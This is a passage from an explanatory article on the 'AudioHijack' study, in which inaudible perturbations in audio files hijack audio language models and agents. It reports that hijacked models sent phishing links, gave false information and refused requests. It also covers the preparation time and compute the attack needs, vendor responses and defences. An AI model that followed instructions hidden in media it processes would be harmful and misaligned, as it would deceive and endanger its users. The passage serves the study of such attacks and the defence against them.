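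The transcript is much less useful against a perturbation, because a separate recogniser would probably miss it. If the hijacked model writes the transcript, the attacker may control the transcript as well. A log of every tool the model used, with the addresses and files involved, would be better evidence of what happened, but it helps only after the attack.

### Harm that needs no tool

Five of the six kinds of misbehaviour in the AudioHijack tests needed only an answer, so confirmation and tool limits don't prevent them.

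Phishing links are the easiest of these to control in software. A product that summarises recordings could remove every web address from the answer, or show only those that the user supplied. False information is harder to control. Chen and colleagues used obvious falsehoods, which most users would recognise. A false statement about who agreed to what in a meeting would be more dangerous, because the user asked for a summary to avoid listening to the recording.

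They did not try statements tailored to a recording, but their method does not require the false sentence to be absurd. The user could check important points against the recording, and a product could make this easier by linking each point to a time in the audio. If the linked passage did not support the point, she would know something was wrong.

### Microsoft's reply

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral AI and gave them examples of working attacks. The technology site Futurism reported that Mistral did not respond to a request for comment from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding further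 protection.

Microsoft's description of the study is accurate, because the researchers did not attack a finished product. Requiring confirmation for every email would have prevented some of the harm they demonstrated.

However, the statement doesn't mention a fix to the model or name any protection that Microsoft has tested against this attack. It also leaves protection to developers, who may not know that a recording can hijack their product. Some obvious protections, including a warning in the prompt and a check of the answer, did poorly in the study. Limits on actions would probably do better, but they would not have stopped Microsoft's agent from refusing requests or giving false information, as it did in most trials.

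An application can also increase the danger, because a finished assistant may have access to private files, messages and payments, while the researchers gave their agents four simple tools. Testing the model directly therefore doesn't necessarily exaggerate the risk.

### From demonstration to real attacks

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on AudioHijack, *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), describes a demonstration by researchers, not an attack on real users. According to the entry's summary, which is marked as AI-generated, the method can hijack smart speakers, but the experiments did not include any.

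The researchers gave their files directly to the models, so the experiments did not test whether a video playing in the background could take over a nearby phone, as Futurism asked readers to imagine. A more realistic danger is that someone uploads a tampered file or an assistant fetches one.

Preparing such a file does not take especially long. Chen told *IEEE Spectrum* that it takes about half an hour. In the study, the team used a server with two graphics processors and needed 32 minutes to alter 15 seconds of a one-minute clip and 107 minutes for a ten-minute clip. They also published their code and data, which helps other researchers test defences but makes the attack easier to copy.

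A real attack could easily go unnoticed, because a refusal or wrong answer would resemble an ordinary model mistake. Investigators would need the original audio file, because the perturbation might no longer work in a compressed copy. They would also need the tool-use log and the exact version of the model, since the recording might not affect a later version.

A vendor can't show that it has fixed the problem just by replaying the published recordings. A perturbation depends on the weights of the model it was made for, so a routine update could make old recordings fail while leaving the new model just as vulnerable to new ones. For a convincing test, the vendor would need to prepare new attacks against the updated model and run them on the finished product, with its confirmations and tool limits switched on.
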